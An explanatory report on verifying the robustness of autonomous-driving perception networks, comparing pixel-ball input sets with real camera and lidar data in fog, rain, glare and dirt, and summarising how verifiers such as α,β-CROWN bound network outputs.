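# Robustness of perception in autonomous driving: verified input sets and real sensor data

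## Perception, verified input sets and what sensors record

Perception is the part of an automated driving system that turns sensor data into objects, distances and lanes or, in end-to-end systems, directly into a driving command. The data come mainly from cameras and from lidar, a sensor that times reflected laser pulses to produce a cloud of 3D points. Neural networks do most of the conversion, which they learn from recorded examples. Nobody writes down the rules they learn, so engineers cannot check a network by reading it as they would the code of a brake controller. They test it on recorded data, in simulators and on the road.

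Formal verification proves mathematically that a network's output has a desired property for every input in a defined set, called the verified input set. The proof's value depends on how well that set matches what sensors record on a real road. Fog, low sun, dirt, smoke and unfamiliar scenes alter the data in ways the set may not include.

Interest in these proofs grew out of adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network answer wrongly. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, list such attacks on traffic sign recognition, vehicle detection, lane segmentation and lidar perception. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, computed the largest disturbance that a network provably tolerates, with self-driving cars in mind. They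 proposed using this number as a "formal interface" between sensors and network. The network's designers would guarantee correct output up to a certain error, and the sensor's designers would keep the error below it. This division of labour is sensible, but it assumes that a real sensor's errors in bad weather have the same form as the errors in the proof.

### From pixels to boxes and steering commands

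A network receives a colour camera image as a list of numbers, one each for the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel. An image of 52 by 52 pixels has 8,112 of them. Image files commonly store each brightness as one of 256 grey levels, from 0 to 255. For the network, these values are usually scaled to between 0 and 1, so one grey level is about 0.004. The first layer multiplies the numbers by its trained weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to each sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Each later layer does the same with the results of the layer before it.

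The last step is easiest to follow in a small object detector from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a report on the field's annual contest by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). The detector takes a picture of exactly the size given above and divides it into a grid of 13 by 13 cells. It outputs five candidate boxes per cell, with 25 numbers per box for the position, the kind of object and a confidence score. Every picture therefore yields 845 candidate boxes, even if it shows an empty road. In a working detector, ordinary software then discards the boxes with low confidence and keeps the rest as detections.

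An end-to-end driving network does not pass bounding boxes to a later module. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) trained small steering networks in CARLA, an open driving simulator. The smallest network takes an 84 by 28 pixel crop of the front-camera image and outputs one number, the steering angle as a fraction of its limit.

A lidar network takes a list of points, each with three coordinates and usually a signal strength, and commonly outputs a list of three-dimensional boxes. The number of points can change between scans because fog, for instance, weakens some returns and adds false ones. An input set that lets every point move by a centimetre therefore does not include a scan in which half the points are missing.

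### Testing examples and proving a statement

A test runs the network on chosen inputs, and its result holds for those inputs. A proof covers a whole set, including members that nobody has photographed. The difference in scale is hard to exaggerate. Let each of the 8,112 numbers in the small picture rise by one grey level, fall by one or stay put, and the count of possible pictures has 3,871 digits. A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property for every input in such a set, or else to find an input that breaks it. It deals with the pictures together, typically by pushing whole ranges of values through the layers. What it tries to prove has this form:

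**for all x in S, the output f(x) satisfies P**

Here f is the network, S the set of inputs and P the property that the output must have. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines a specification as a pair of conditions, one on the input (S) and one on the output (P). In the VNN-COMP contest, the teams that propose the benchmarks add a particular network and a time limit, and a run ends with a proof, a counterexample or no answer. A method is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. A sound proof can still mislead if S or P is badly chosen, and so can a counterexample, because S may contain pictures that no camera would take.

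The most common S is a small neighbourhood of one recorded image x₀. It contains every image in which no pixel value differs from x₀ by more than epsilon:

S = { x : |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i }

Mathematicians call this a ball, although under this measure of distance it is a many-dimensional cube. The usual P for a classifier is that the label stays the same throughout the ball. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) states this as the condition that the correct class scores higher than every other class throughout the ball.

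Steering needs a different P, and Ghalan and colleagues derive theirs from the width of the lane. The lane measures 3.500 m and the simulated car 2.164 m, which leaves 0.668 m on either side of a centred car. If a small steering error Δδ persists for T seconds at speed v, a car with wheelbase L drifts sideways by

y(T) = v²T²Δδ / (2L)

Setting y to 0.668 m and solving for Δδ gives the largest tolerable error. At 20 mph it was 0.0120 of the 70-degree steering limit, or about 0.84 degrees. Most of the terms come from the lane and the car, but Ghalan and colleagues fitted the constant T on one simulated highway and reused it unchanged on a second road. The tolerable error is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so with the same T a car at 40 mph could tolerate only a quarter of the error, and a proof at one speed does not carry over to another.

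### The set, the design domain and the distribution

Manufacturers describe in words where their vehicles can drive. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a driving system is meant to work, and California's regulations define it similarly. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) describes the ODD of a large driverless fleet. It includes every speed limit, all hours of day and night, and "all rain, fog, and other conditions", except widespread snow or ice on the road. Under draft United Nations rules, summarized by the law firm Sidley in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), manufacturers would likewise describe geographic limits, road characteristics, weather, lighting and other road users.

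Such a description is adequate for a regulator or a passenger, but a verifier cannot use it, because the word "fog" does not determine which possible images belong to the domain. Membership of S, by contrast, is determined by arithmetic. Translating the description into S requires a model of what fog does to a particular camera. Any error in that model carries over into S, and proving properties over S does not reveal it.

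A third, separate concept is the sensor distribution, which describes how often each possible sensor reading occurs in real driving. It depends on the camera and its position, the city and the season. Engineers cannot write it down in full, so they work from samples, which are scarce where they matter most. Mohamed and Huang (2026) point out in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* that real fog recordings are scarce, and that the existing ones show fewer vehicles and pedestrians per frame because streets tend to be emptier in fog.

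A domain can thus include fog even if S contains no foggy images. S can also contain vast numbers of images that never occur, such as a clear road with unrelated changes to every pixel. Even a well-chosen S does not specify how often its images occur, so an operator cannot use a proof over S to determine whether the next hour of driving has a 99% or a 9% probability of staying within the set.

Geng and colleagues measured this mismatch on handwritten digits, not road scenes, and found that 0% of unseen test images lay in provably safe neighbourhoods of the training images. A new image of the digit 1 is typically further from its nearest training image than some adversarial example is, so a provably safe ball that excludes the adversarial example also excludes the new image. When they instead defined each set by a pattern of active neurons in the network, with one pattern per digit, the provable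 sets covered up to 84% of the test images. These sets describe the interior of a network, however, and do not translate directly into weather or lighting. According to *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024), nearly all existing work still relies on neighbourhoods of reference data.

### A dark car in fog

Fog is a good case for comparing S with a sensor, because a short formula describes it. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, used it to add fog to clear photographs of streets, and Mohamed and Huang still build on it:

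I = J t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

J is the brightness of an object in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the object's distance from the camera in metres, and t is the fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera. The coefficient β sets how thick the fog is. Visibility is the distance at which t drops to 0.05, or 2.996/β. Fog is defined as visibility below 1 km.

Take fog with β = 0.03 per metre, a visibility of about 100 m, and a dark car of brightness 0.20 at a distance of 50 m. Let the fog light be 0.80. Then

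t = exp(−0.03 × 50) = exp(−1.5) ≈ 0.22

I ≈ 0.20 × 0.22 + 0.80 × 0.78 ≈ 0.67

The car's pixels rise from 0.20 to 0.67, a change of roughly 119 grey levels out of 255. The other rows below are for the same car at the same distance in thinner fog. The three middle values of β come from *SynFog* (2024), a synthetic fog dataset for driving.

| Visibility | β per metre | t at 50 m | Car's brightness | Change in grey levels |
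|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.003 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 21 |
| 600 m | 0.005 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 34 |
| 300 m | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 60 |
| 150 m | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 97 |
| 100 m | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 119 |

Verification benchmarks allow much smaller pixel changes. In the traffic sign benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, epsilon is 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 grey levels, and for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, it ranges from 1 to 8. Even the thinnest fog in the table moves the image of the car outside the largest of these balls. In the thickest fog, the car's pixels would stay inside that ball only if the car were within about 3.4 m of the camera.

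Centring the ball on a foggy photograph does not remove the difficulty, because fog shrinks the difference in brightness between any two objects at the same distance by the factor t. If the road beside the car has a brightness of 0.35, the car and road differ by 38 grey levels in clear air and by fewer than 9 in the 100 m fog. A ball of 5 grey levels around the foggy picture therefore contains pictures in which the car and road are the same shade, and no network could be expected to find the car in those pictures from its brightness.

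The arithmetic is rough. Sakaridis and colleagues note that the formula assumes evenly spread fog and a constant fog light, which generally holds only by day. The formula also describes light, not stored pixel values. For that reason, *From Fog Chamber to Aircraft Window* (2026), which reports work with real fog in a small chamber, does not estimate the fog's thickness from the images, since nobody had separately calibrated the camera's response and exposure. A camera with automatic exposure might well darken the foggy picture, but the picture would still fall outside the small ball, because epsilon limits the change in every pixel. In a camera with a linear response, an exposure short enough to return the car to 0.20 would lower a patch of sky from 0.80 to 0.24, a change of about 143 grey levels.

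A more serious worry is that realistic-looking fog may not affect the network as real fog would. Ghalan and colleagues fitted the formula to CARLA's rendered fog and reproduced the road area of the images fairly well (R² = 0.848). But their steering network responded far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the rendered fog, and they dropped the formula. This result shows that resemblance between images is a poor test of whether an input set is the right one, though it does not show which of the two is closer to real fog, because CARLA's fog is also simulated.

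Raising epsilon to 119 would make the ball include images that no camera can form. Ghalan and colleagues observe this about a ball large enough to hold a night image, and the same is true for thick fog. At an epsilon of 0.5, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, the ball around every image contains the same blank mid-grey picture, so a classifier robust on all these balls would have to give it every label at once. With the scene and the fog light fixed, the formula gives a single curve of images as β grows, and S could be that curve. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) makes the general point that pixel balls do not capture the low-dimensional structure of many real effects. Often, however, there is no formula for the curve. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives variation in snow as an example.

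### What the evidence has to answer

To judge any proof about a perception network, one has to ask whether S contains the inputs that occur and whether P is the property that safety needs. The fog calculation bears on the first question, and the small detector illustrates the second. The detector's property holds if at least one box reports the right object with enough confidence, even if other boxes report objects that do not exist. The detector could therefore satisfy the property on every frame while the car brakes for phantom objects. The difference between what a proof or standard states and what safe driving requires is called the specification gap, and it can arise in S or in P.

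Different kinds of evidence cover different parts of this problem. Sensor measurements in fog, rain and glare show which inputs occur, at least for the devices and conditions tested. Proofs establish what a network does on all of S, but not what it does outside S. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) warns that proofs about whole vision-based systems often rest on rigid assumptions, such as bounded errors or a known distribution. Certificates from random sampling give a guarantee that holds with a stated probability, and *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes methods that use statistical bounds on perception error in a proof about the vehicle's motion. Trials on real vehicles can close the loop, meaning that the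 system's outputs move the car and so change its next inputs. This matters because, in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), disturbances with little effect on recorded data still caused failures when a full-scale car was driving. Crash investigations and recalls reveal conditions that were missing from specifications, but they seldom show how often the same conditions passed without harm. Standards and regulators' documents show what a manufacturer must state and argue, so they are evidence about the P and the design domain that society asks for, but not about how any particular network behaves.

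## Measurements of cameras and lidars in weather, glare and dirt

During an exposure, each pixel of a camera collects photons and converts them into electric charge, which the camera stores as a grey level. Weather, sunlight and dirt affect this process at different points, so they cause errors of different sizes and shapes in the image. A lidar supplies its own light and has different weaknesses.

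### What happens to a camera image

Fog scatters light on its way to the camera, so contrast falls with distance. Rain and falling snow also scatter light, and the drops or flakes nearest the lens appear as streaks and spots.

Glare occurs when the sun or a headlamp shines into the lens and the glass scatters some of that light across the picture. The scattered light reduces the contrast of near and distant objects alike. The brightest pixels may also saturate. Once a pixel has filled with charge, the camera stores the maximum value, 255, no matter how much more light arrives. A pale van and the sky behind it can then have exactly the same value, and no software can recover the difference from that picture. A shorter exposure avoids saturation but leaves less light for the shadows.

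Camera images are noisier in the dark because photons arrive at random. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count typically varies by √N, which is 1% for 10,000 photons but 10% for 100. If a camera at night amplifies its signal so strongly that 625 photons produce grey level 255, a surface of brightness 0.2 yields 125 photons on average. That count typically varies by 11 photons, or about 4.6 grey levels. Of all these effects, noise is the most similar to the small, independent changes that a pixel ball allows. Yet in a picture with 8,112 such values, around eight would differ from their average by more than 15 grey levels, which would put the picture outside the largest ball in the traffic sign benchmark.

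A longer exposure collects more light but blurs whatever moves. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car crossing 10 m ahead at 10 m/s blurs across ten pixels during an exposure of a hundredth of a second. If the camera shakes or turns, the whole picture blurs.

Water and dirt on the lens or windscreen are too close to be in focus. A drop bends light and mud blocks it, and both leave a soft patch that stays in the same place in the image as the scene moves. Mist can cover the whole lens. For *S2R-Bench*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) drove about 700 km around Beijing in the winter of 2023–24 with a camera, a lidar and two radars. Their recordings from snowy days include images blurred by mist or dust.

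### Lidar in a fog chamber

The power P of a returning lidar pulse depends on the distance R, the reflectivity ρ of the surface and the fog coefficient β:

P ∝ (ρ / R²) · exp(−2βR)

The factor of 2 accounts for the lidar's light crossing the fog twice, out and back. In fog with 100 m visibility, 22% of the light from a car 50 m away reaches a camera, but a lidar receives only 5% of the echo it would get in clear air.

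In *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?*, Li, Duthon and colleagues (2020) tested a Velodyne UltraPuck, a widely used 903 nm lidar, in a 30 m fog chamber at the French public agency Cerema. They placed test boards, a dummy, a car and two traffic signs 5 to 27 m from the lidar. Each test began in dense fog with about 10 m of visibility. As the fog thinned, they noted the visibility at which the lidar first gave the true distance. They then fitted a statistical model to the measurements, and the table shows its predictions for the darkest and the most reflective surfaces.

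| Distance of surface | Visibility needed, darkest surface | Visibility needed, strongest reflector |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 80 m | 10 m |
| 15 m | 99 m | 11 m |
| 20 m | 103 m | 12 m |
| 25 m | 135 m | 14 m |

Tyres and car windows are close to the dark end of this scale, and traffic signs are near the other end. At 25 m, the lidar would miss a car's tyres in fog where a person can see more than 100 m, but would detect a traffic sign in fog where a person can see less than 15 m. Parts of the same car disappear at different visibilities, and in the chamber the number plate appeared well before the windows. The predictions for dark surfaces are rough, with an average error of 22 m at distances of 20 to 25 m, and the chamber was too short to test the ranges that matter on a motorway.

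Weakening of the pulse is probably not the main reason for these losses. By the formula, 47% of the clear-air echo remains at 10 m when visibility is 80 m. In clear air, the same surface at 25 m returns 16% of what it returns at 10 m, and the lidar measured it there without trouble. Fog also produces its own echo. Li and colleagues had set the lidar to report only the strongest return of each pulse, and in dense fog it reported distances far shorter than the true ones. A film of water may also have darkened the surfaces, since wet materials reflect less diffusely than dry ones. Whatever the cause, points jump by metres, so a set that allows only centimetre shifts cannot include them.

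A specification that gives only the visibility in metres does not describe a fog completely, because it omits droplet size. *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (2019) describes tests in the same chamber with two kinds of fog, one with small droplets and one with large droplets.

Other conditions also add or remove lidar points. Snowflakes and wheel spray reflect pulses and produce points in front of the real objects. A mirror-like surface, such as a puddle or polished bodywork, deflects the pulse, so the lidar receives nothing or measures the distance to a reflected object. Sunlight adds background light that makes the echo harder to detect. A pulse from another vehicle's lidar can be mistaken for an echo and create a point in empty space.

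### Detection distance as a matter of chance

Sensor measurements are not enough to predict when a network will miss an object. The usual detector scores average over images taken at near and far distances, but planning depends on the distance at which detections are reliable. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats detection as random, with a probability that depends on distance.

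The tests took place on the Virginia Smart Roads, a test track with towers that produce rain. A car with cameras, lidar and radar drove towards a red sedan and a dummy pedestrian, both one lane to the side, and recorded them at distances from about 250 m down to 4 m. The runs covered dry daylight, rainy daylight, rainy night and rainy night with streetlights. The paper's main text gives the rainfall as 64 mm per hour and its supplement as 20 and 40, so the intensity is uncertain, but even the lowest figure is heavy rain.

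The 1,231 camera images then went through ten networks that had learned from general photo collections. Half of them draw boxes and half outline an object's pixels. Jiang and colleagues gave every result a score y, which is the network's confidence multiplied by the overlap between the predicted and the true outline. A smooth curve describes how the mean score changes with distance, and a statistical test finds the distances at which the scatter changes. Assuming that scores follow a normal distribution around the curve, they define the Perception Characteristics Distance (PCD) as

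PCD = max { x : P(y > y\*) > p\* }

This is the farthest distance x at which the score exceeds a required level y\* with more than a required probability p\*. For example, two networks might both have a mean score of 0.6 at some distance, where y\* is 0.5. A network whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 exceeds that level with a probability of 84%, but with a standard deviation of 0.3 the probability is only 63%. If p\* is 70%, only the first network passes at that distance, even though the means are equal.

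To avoid depending on one choice of y\* and p\*, Jiang and colleagues averaged the distance over many choices. The results for box detection of the car, in metres, were:

| Detector | Dry day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night, streetlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 105 | 57 | 4 | 5 |
| Grounding DINO | 93 | 87 | 30 | 34 |
| DyHead | 71 | 66 | 22 | 37 |
| YOLOX | 73 | 52 | 24 | 32 |
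| GLIP | 60 | 43 | 37 | 34 |

Four of the five detectors lost more distance when night fell in the rain than when rain fell in daylight. The best and worst detectors on a dry day swapped places on a rainy night, so clear-weather results would have been a poor basis for choosing a network here. The detector with the highest average precision, a standard measure that combines missed and false detections, does not always have the longest reliable distance either. On the rainy night, DyHead had the highest average precision, but GLIP had the longest reliable distance.

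The pedestrian results are poorer and harder to explain. Average detection distances ranged from 14 to 27 m on a dry day and from 3 to 14 m on a rainy night with streetlights. Streetlights shortened the distance for all five detectors, although they had lengthened it for the car with four of the five. GLIP detected the dummy from farther away in rain than in dry daylight. These reversals may come from the particular scene, since the experiment used only one dummy, dressed in a plastic poncho that made it easier to see. The experiment also included no tests on a dry night, so it cannot show the effect of darkness without rain.

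Two features of the definition matter for its use in a specification. It takes the farthest distance that meets the requirement, even if some nearer distances do not, and on rainy nights the results changed abruptly with the thresholds. It also gives the probability for a single frame at a given distance but not the probability of ten misses in a row, though such a run may determine whether a car brakes in time.

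### How artificial weather is made

Few groups have a rain track, so many robustness tests use a corruption benchmark, which adds artificial effects such as fog, blur and noise to recorded data. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, collected 38 such effects from 20 sources. Besides fog and snow, the list includes inverted colours, zigzag lines and black rectangles. They increased each effect until they could no longer make out the scene, took the level just before that as the maximum, and divided the range into five equal steps. Level 3 fog was therefore set by eye and has no stated visibility in metres. They note that many of the effects do not occur naturally. The effects may still be useful for finding faults, but passing such a test does not show that a system is robust over any stated range of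 weather.

Other benchmarks use physical units. *Development of An Effective Corruption-Related Scenario-Based Testing Approach for Robustness Verification* (2023) reports tests of a detector in simulated fog, with visibility reduced from 200 m to 20 m. The detector's average precision fell by 69% in city scenes and by 49% on a highway, most steeply below 50 m. The same fog thus reduced precision more in front of a busy background, so a visibility limit found on one kind of road may not hold on another.

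For lidar, the programs recalculate each point of a clear scan. In *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic dataset, the simulated fog weakens each beam on the way out and back. Where the fog's own echo would be stronger than the object's, the program replaces the point with a nearer one, much as happened in the chamber. *ResLPR* (2025) describes similar programs for snow and rain, which place random particles in the path of each beam according to the snowfall or rain rate. An overview in *WILD SAM* (2026) also includes programs for exhaust gas in cold weather. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that such physics-based programs often rely on simplifying assumptions and that attenuation in rain and snow is hard to model accurately.

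Some simulated effects have little physical basis. In *RoboDriveVLM* (2025), "brightness" for lidar means random errors of typically 2 m on 1%, 3% or 5% of the points. Its fog is more realistic, but it takes the camera fog levels from an image library and sets the lidar fog with a physical coefficient, matching the two only by the labels easy, mid and hard. An easy camera image and an easy lidar scan may therefore show different amounts of fog, and for a system that combines sensors, this match matters as much as the realism of either. *FogDrive* uses the same coefficient for both sensors, with visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 m, but leaves the radar data clean.

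### The same networks in artificial and real weather

The most direct test of artificial weather is to run the same networks on artificial and real conditions. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* for semantic segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel to a class such as road, car or pedestrian. They used networks trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes in good weather. To create the artificial conditions, they applied the 15 effects of Common Corruptions, a popular benchmark, to Cityscapes pictures at severity level 3 of 5. For real conditions, they used the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences (ACDC), which contains street scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow, along with pictures of nearly the same views in clear conditions.

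They then tested whether the networks that did well on the artificial effects also did well on the real images in ACDC. The average score over all 15 effects had a correlation of 0.76 with the ACDC score, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. The correlation between artificial and real snow was 0.87, but it was only 0.35 for fog and 0.27 between artificial brightness and real night. The last result is unsurprising, because the brightness effect makes pictures lighter.

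Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial effects are generally a reliable proxy for real ones, and that researchers do not need to photograph bad weather. The average does seem useful for comparing networks with little effort, but the conclusion is too strong for fog. A correlation of 0.35 means that the artificial fog scores account for about 12% of the variation in the real ones, so a developer who picked the best network in artificial fog would learn little about how it performs in real fog. A high correlation also does not imply equal scores, since every network could do far worse in real snow than in artificial snow and still keep its rank.

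Networks' scores on pictures with artificial frost, which is a photograph of ice laid over the picture, had a correlation of 0.68 with their scores in real fog, almost twice the correlation for artificial fog. An effect that looks nothing like fog can evidently predict which networks will do well in it. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) presents the same correlations and treats even the weak ones as an argument for artificial effects. But a proof needs an input set that contains the real pictures, and a correlation between scores cannot show that a set built from an artificial effect does.

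Wang and colleagues compared the scores of a camera detector, SMOKE, and a lidar detector, PointPillars, both trained on clear scenes. The table gives their scores for detecting cars, out of 100, with the range across several simulation programs.

| Condition | Camera, real | Camera, simulated | Lidar, real | Lidar, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light snow | 25 | 22–31 | 54 | 15–33 |
| Moderate snow | 9 | 15–22 | 58 | 19–33 |
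| Fog | 8 | 23–31 | 38 | 24 |
| Strong light | 22 | 16–31 | 31 | 25–33 |
| Blurred picture | 15 | 23–30 | – | – |

Compared with real data from different scenes, the simulated fog looks much too mild for the camera and the simulated snow too harsh for the lidar. The lidar columns are weak evidence about the quality of simulated snow, though, because the real snow scenes were probably easier. The lidar detector scored higher in moderate real snow than in light real snow. One simulation program also produced the same score of 33 for light snow, moderate snow and strong light, so it may have barely changed the scans.

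The camera result for fog is stronger. When Wang and colleagues trained the same detector on real bad weather instead, its score in real fog rose from 8 to 22. Some of the cars in those pictures were therefore visible, and much of the failure came from the detector's unfamiliarity with real fog, a weakness the simulated fog had not exposed.

The two comparisons used different tasks, cities and measures, but in both, simulated camera fog was a poor substitute for real fog. This is awkward for verification, because the fog formula is an obvious candidate for defining a better input set. However, the fog in Common Corruptions does not follow that formula, and neither study tested whether fitting the formula to a particular camera would give better results.

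### Five detectors and a stop sign

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested how combinations of conditions affect five detectors: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, two versions of DETR, and RT-DETR. A simulated car approached a stop sign at 30 mph, and the detectors processed its camera images, almost all of which came from the driving simulator CARLA. The first round covered all 972 combinations of three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction, with four degrees of obstruction. A second round added 1,056 scenarios with more extreme conditions.

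The criterion depends on the vehicle's stopping distance. The average confidence of the five detectors had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 m from the sign, and stay at or above that level. Among the weather settings, fog and a low sun or darkness impaired detection most. On a rainy night with an ambulance partly hiding the sign, the average confidence reached 0.68 at about 17 m, dropped to 0.55 at 14 m, and passed 0.75 only at around 13 m, far too late for a comfortable stop.

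This stopping distance assumes a dry road. On wet asphalt with a third of the dry-road grip, the study's formula gives about 51 m. Rain can thus both shorten the distance at which a car detects an object and lengthen the distance it needs to stop. A criterion with a fixed stopping distance accounts only for the first effect.

The ranking of weather effects is a result about CARLA's simulated weather. A fog density of 67%, for example, is a simulator setting with no stated visibility. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator simplifies weather and leaves out the motion blur of real cameras. Their example of severe sun glare is weaker evidence still, because it places the sun 10 degrees below the horizon, which elsewhere in the study represents night, and also uses an altered stop sign.

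Two runs with a real car both had a person standing partly in front of the sign, and neither took place in bad weather. At 10 mph, the average confidence fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 when the car was 10 m away, then recovered. At 25 mph, it stayed near zero until the car was within its stopping distance of 19 m. These runs confirm that confidence can collapse or rise late outside a simulator, but they give no evidence about fog or low sun. In the faster run, the five detectors agreed almost perfectly while all of them missed the sign, so a safety system that relied on disagreement between networks would not have raised an alarm.

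### Size, extent and duration

For a verified input set, a disturbance's size and duration, the pixels that change together and the sensors affected matter more than its cause. The table is based mainly on the physics of cameras and lidars.

| Condition | Size in a camera image | Pixels that change together | Duration | Sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Over 100 grey levels for distant dark objects | All at the same distance | Minutes to hours | Camera and lidar |
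| Low sun | Up to full saturation | Wide areas | Until the sun or the road changes direction | Camera, with extra noise in lidar |
| Falling snow | Large where a flake appears | Spots | New flakes in every frame | Camera and lidar |
| Noise at night | A few grey levels | Almost none | New in every frame | Camera |
| Motion blur | Large at edges | Along the direction of movement | As long as the movement | Camera |
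| Drop or mud | Large within a patch | The whole patch | Until someone or something removes it | One sensor, or several after heavy spray |

Only noise at night resembles small, independent changes to every pixel. In most other cases, a few quantities, such as fog density or the position of a drop, determine thousands of pixel values.

How long a disturbance lasts matters because a driving system combines many frames. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames and the misses are independent, the probability of ten misses in a row is one in ten billion. If mud on the lens causes the misses, they tend to persist from frame to frame, and the probability may be close to 10%. Failures of different sensors are not independent in fog either, because it weakens both camera and lidar, so multiplying their separate failure rates greatly underestimates how often both fail. Snow affects radar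 less, but in the recordings of Wang and colleagues the radar-based detectors still scored below the lidar-based one in both fog and snow, so radar is not a simple replacement.

None of these designs measures how often such conditions occur. Wang and colleagues have 1,604 frames of fog because they set out to record bad weather, and the Virginia track produces rain on demand. The measurements also do not show whether a vehicle would crash. Jiang's test car passed its targets in the next lane, and a person kept control of the NIST car. If a detector loses a pedestrian between 60 m and 50 m, it may do no harm at low speed, but a brief loss at 15 m could be fatal. The outcome depends on speed, road grip, tracking and braking, which a recording of sensor data leaves out.

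## Proofs that allow every pixel to change slightly

Researchers often use the pixel ball, the small neighbourhood of one recorded image, partly because it is easy to write down. If a pixel was recorded at 100 grey levels and epsilon is 3, it may take any value from 97 to 103, whatever the values of the neighbouring pixels. A verifier starts from these ranges and calculates which outputs the network could produce.

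### Bounding the output of a tiny network

A network with two inputs is enough to show how this works. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let the network compute

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

ReLU is the function that replaces negative values with zero. Suppose y must never exceed 2.5. This property holds because the largest value y reaches is 2, for instance at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. A verifier has to prove this without trying every pair of inputs.

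The simplest method, interval arithmetic, computes a separate range for each quantity. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs at most 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is too high because the two sums cannot both be 2. The first equals 2 only if x₂ = 1, and the second only if x₂ = −1, but interval arithmetic does not account for the input the sums share.

Linear relaxation does record it. Between −2 and 2, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its two end points, so ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1. Using this line for both terms gives

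y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The x₂ terms cancel, which lowers the bound from 4 to 3. The remaining error comes from the gap between the line and the curve, which is widest at z = 0.

Narrower ranges make this gap smaller, so the next step is to split the range of x₁ at 0. If x₁ is between 0 and 1, both sums lie between −1 and 2. The line becomes ReLU(z) ≤ 2(z + 1)/3, and y is at most 2.67. If x₁ is between −1 and 0, the same calculation gives at most 1.33, which is already below 2.5. Splitting the first half again at x₁ = 0.5 gives bounds of 1.8 and 2.4. This completes the proof, because y is now below 2.5 on every piece.

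CROWN, the method behind several leading verifiers, applies linear relaxation to networks with many layers. It encloses each ReLU between a line above and a line below, then traces the bounds back to the pixels. α-CROWN refines this method by adjusting the slopes of the lines to tighten the final bound. Branch and bound repeatedly splits the problem into smaller cases, and β-CROWN adds the conditions from each split to the linear bounds.

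Image networks have too many pixels to split on each input, so verifiers usually split on neurons. In the tiny network, each of the two sums is either positive or negative, which gives four cases. Within each case, y is linear, and the bound is exactly 2. But every neuron that can take either sign doubles the number of cases, so 30 such neurons give more than a billion. Branch and bound succeeds only if it can discard most of these cases early.

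A verifier that stopped after linear relaxation would not have proved y ≤ 2.5, even though the property is true. To refute a property, a verifier must find a counterexample, such as the input (1, 0) for y ≤ 1.5. Whether an instance is solved therefore depends on the method and the time limit as much as on the network, so failing to prove a property does not show that the network is unsafe.

### What verifiers proved in 2026

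The verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines these techniques, won the VNN-COMP contest in 2026. It also won in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The table gives its 2026 results on the image benchmarks most relevant to driving, as reported by Ladner and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Instances | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
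|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, three binarised networks | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small YOLO object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| CCTSDB-YOLO, traffic sign detection | 39 | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| Two small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

No tool in the contest proved any traffic sign instance safe. The benchmark uses nine photographs of German signs, three for each network, and tests each at an epsilon of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 grey levels. Tools found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances, so at least eight of the photographs have one. At least five have one within 3 grey levels, which is less than typical camera noise at night. The other nine instances are unsolved and may or may not be safe. The networks are binarised, so most of their internal values can only be −1 or +1, which saves computation, and straight lines fit such sudden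 jumps poorly.

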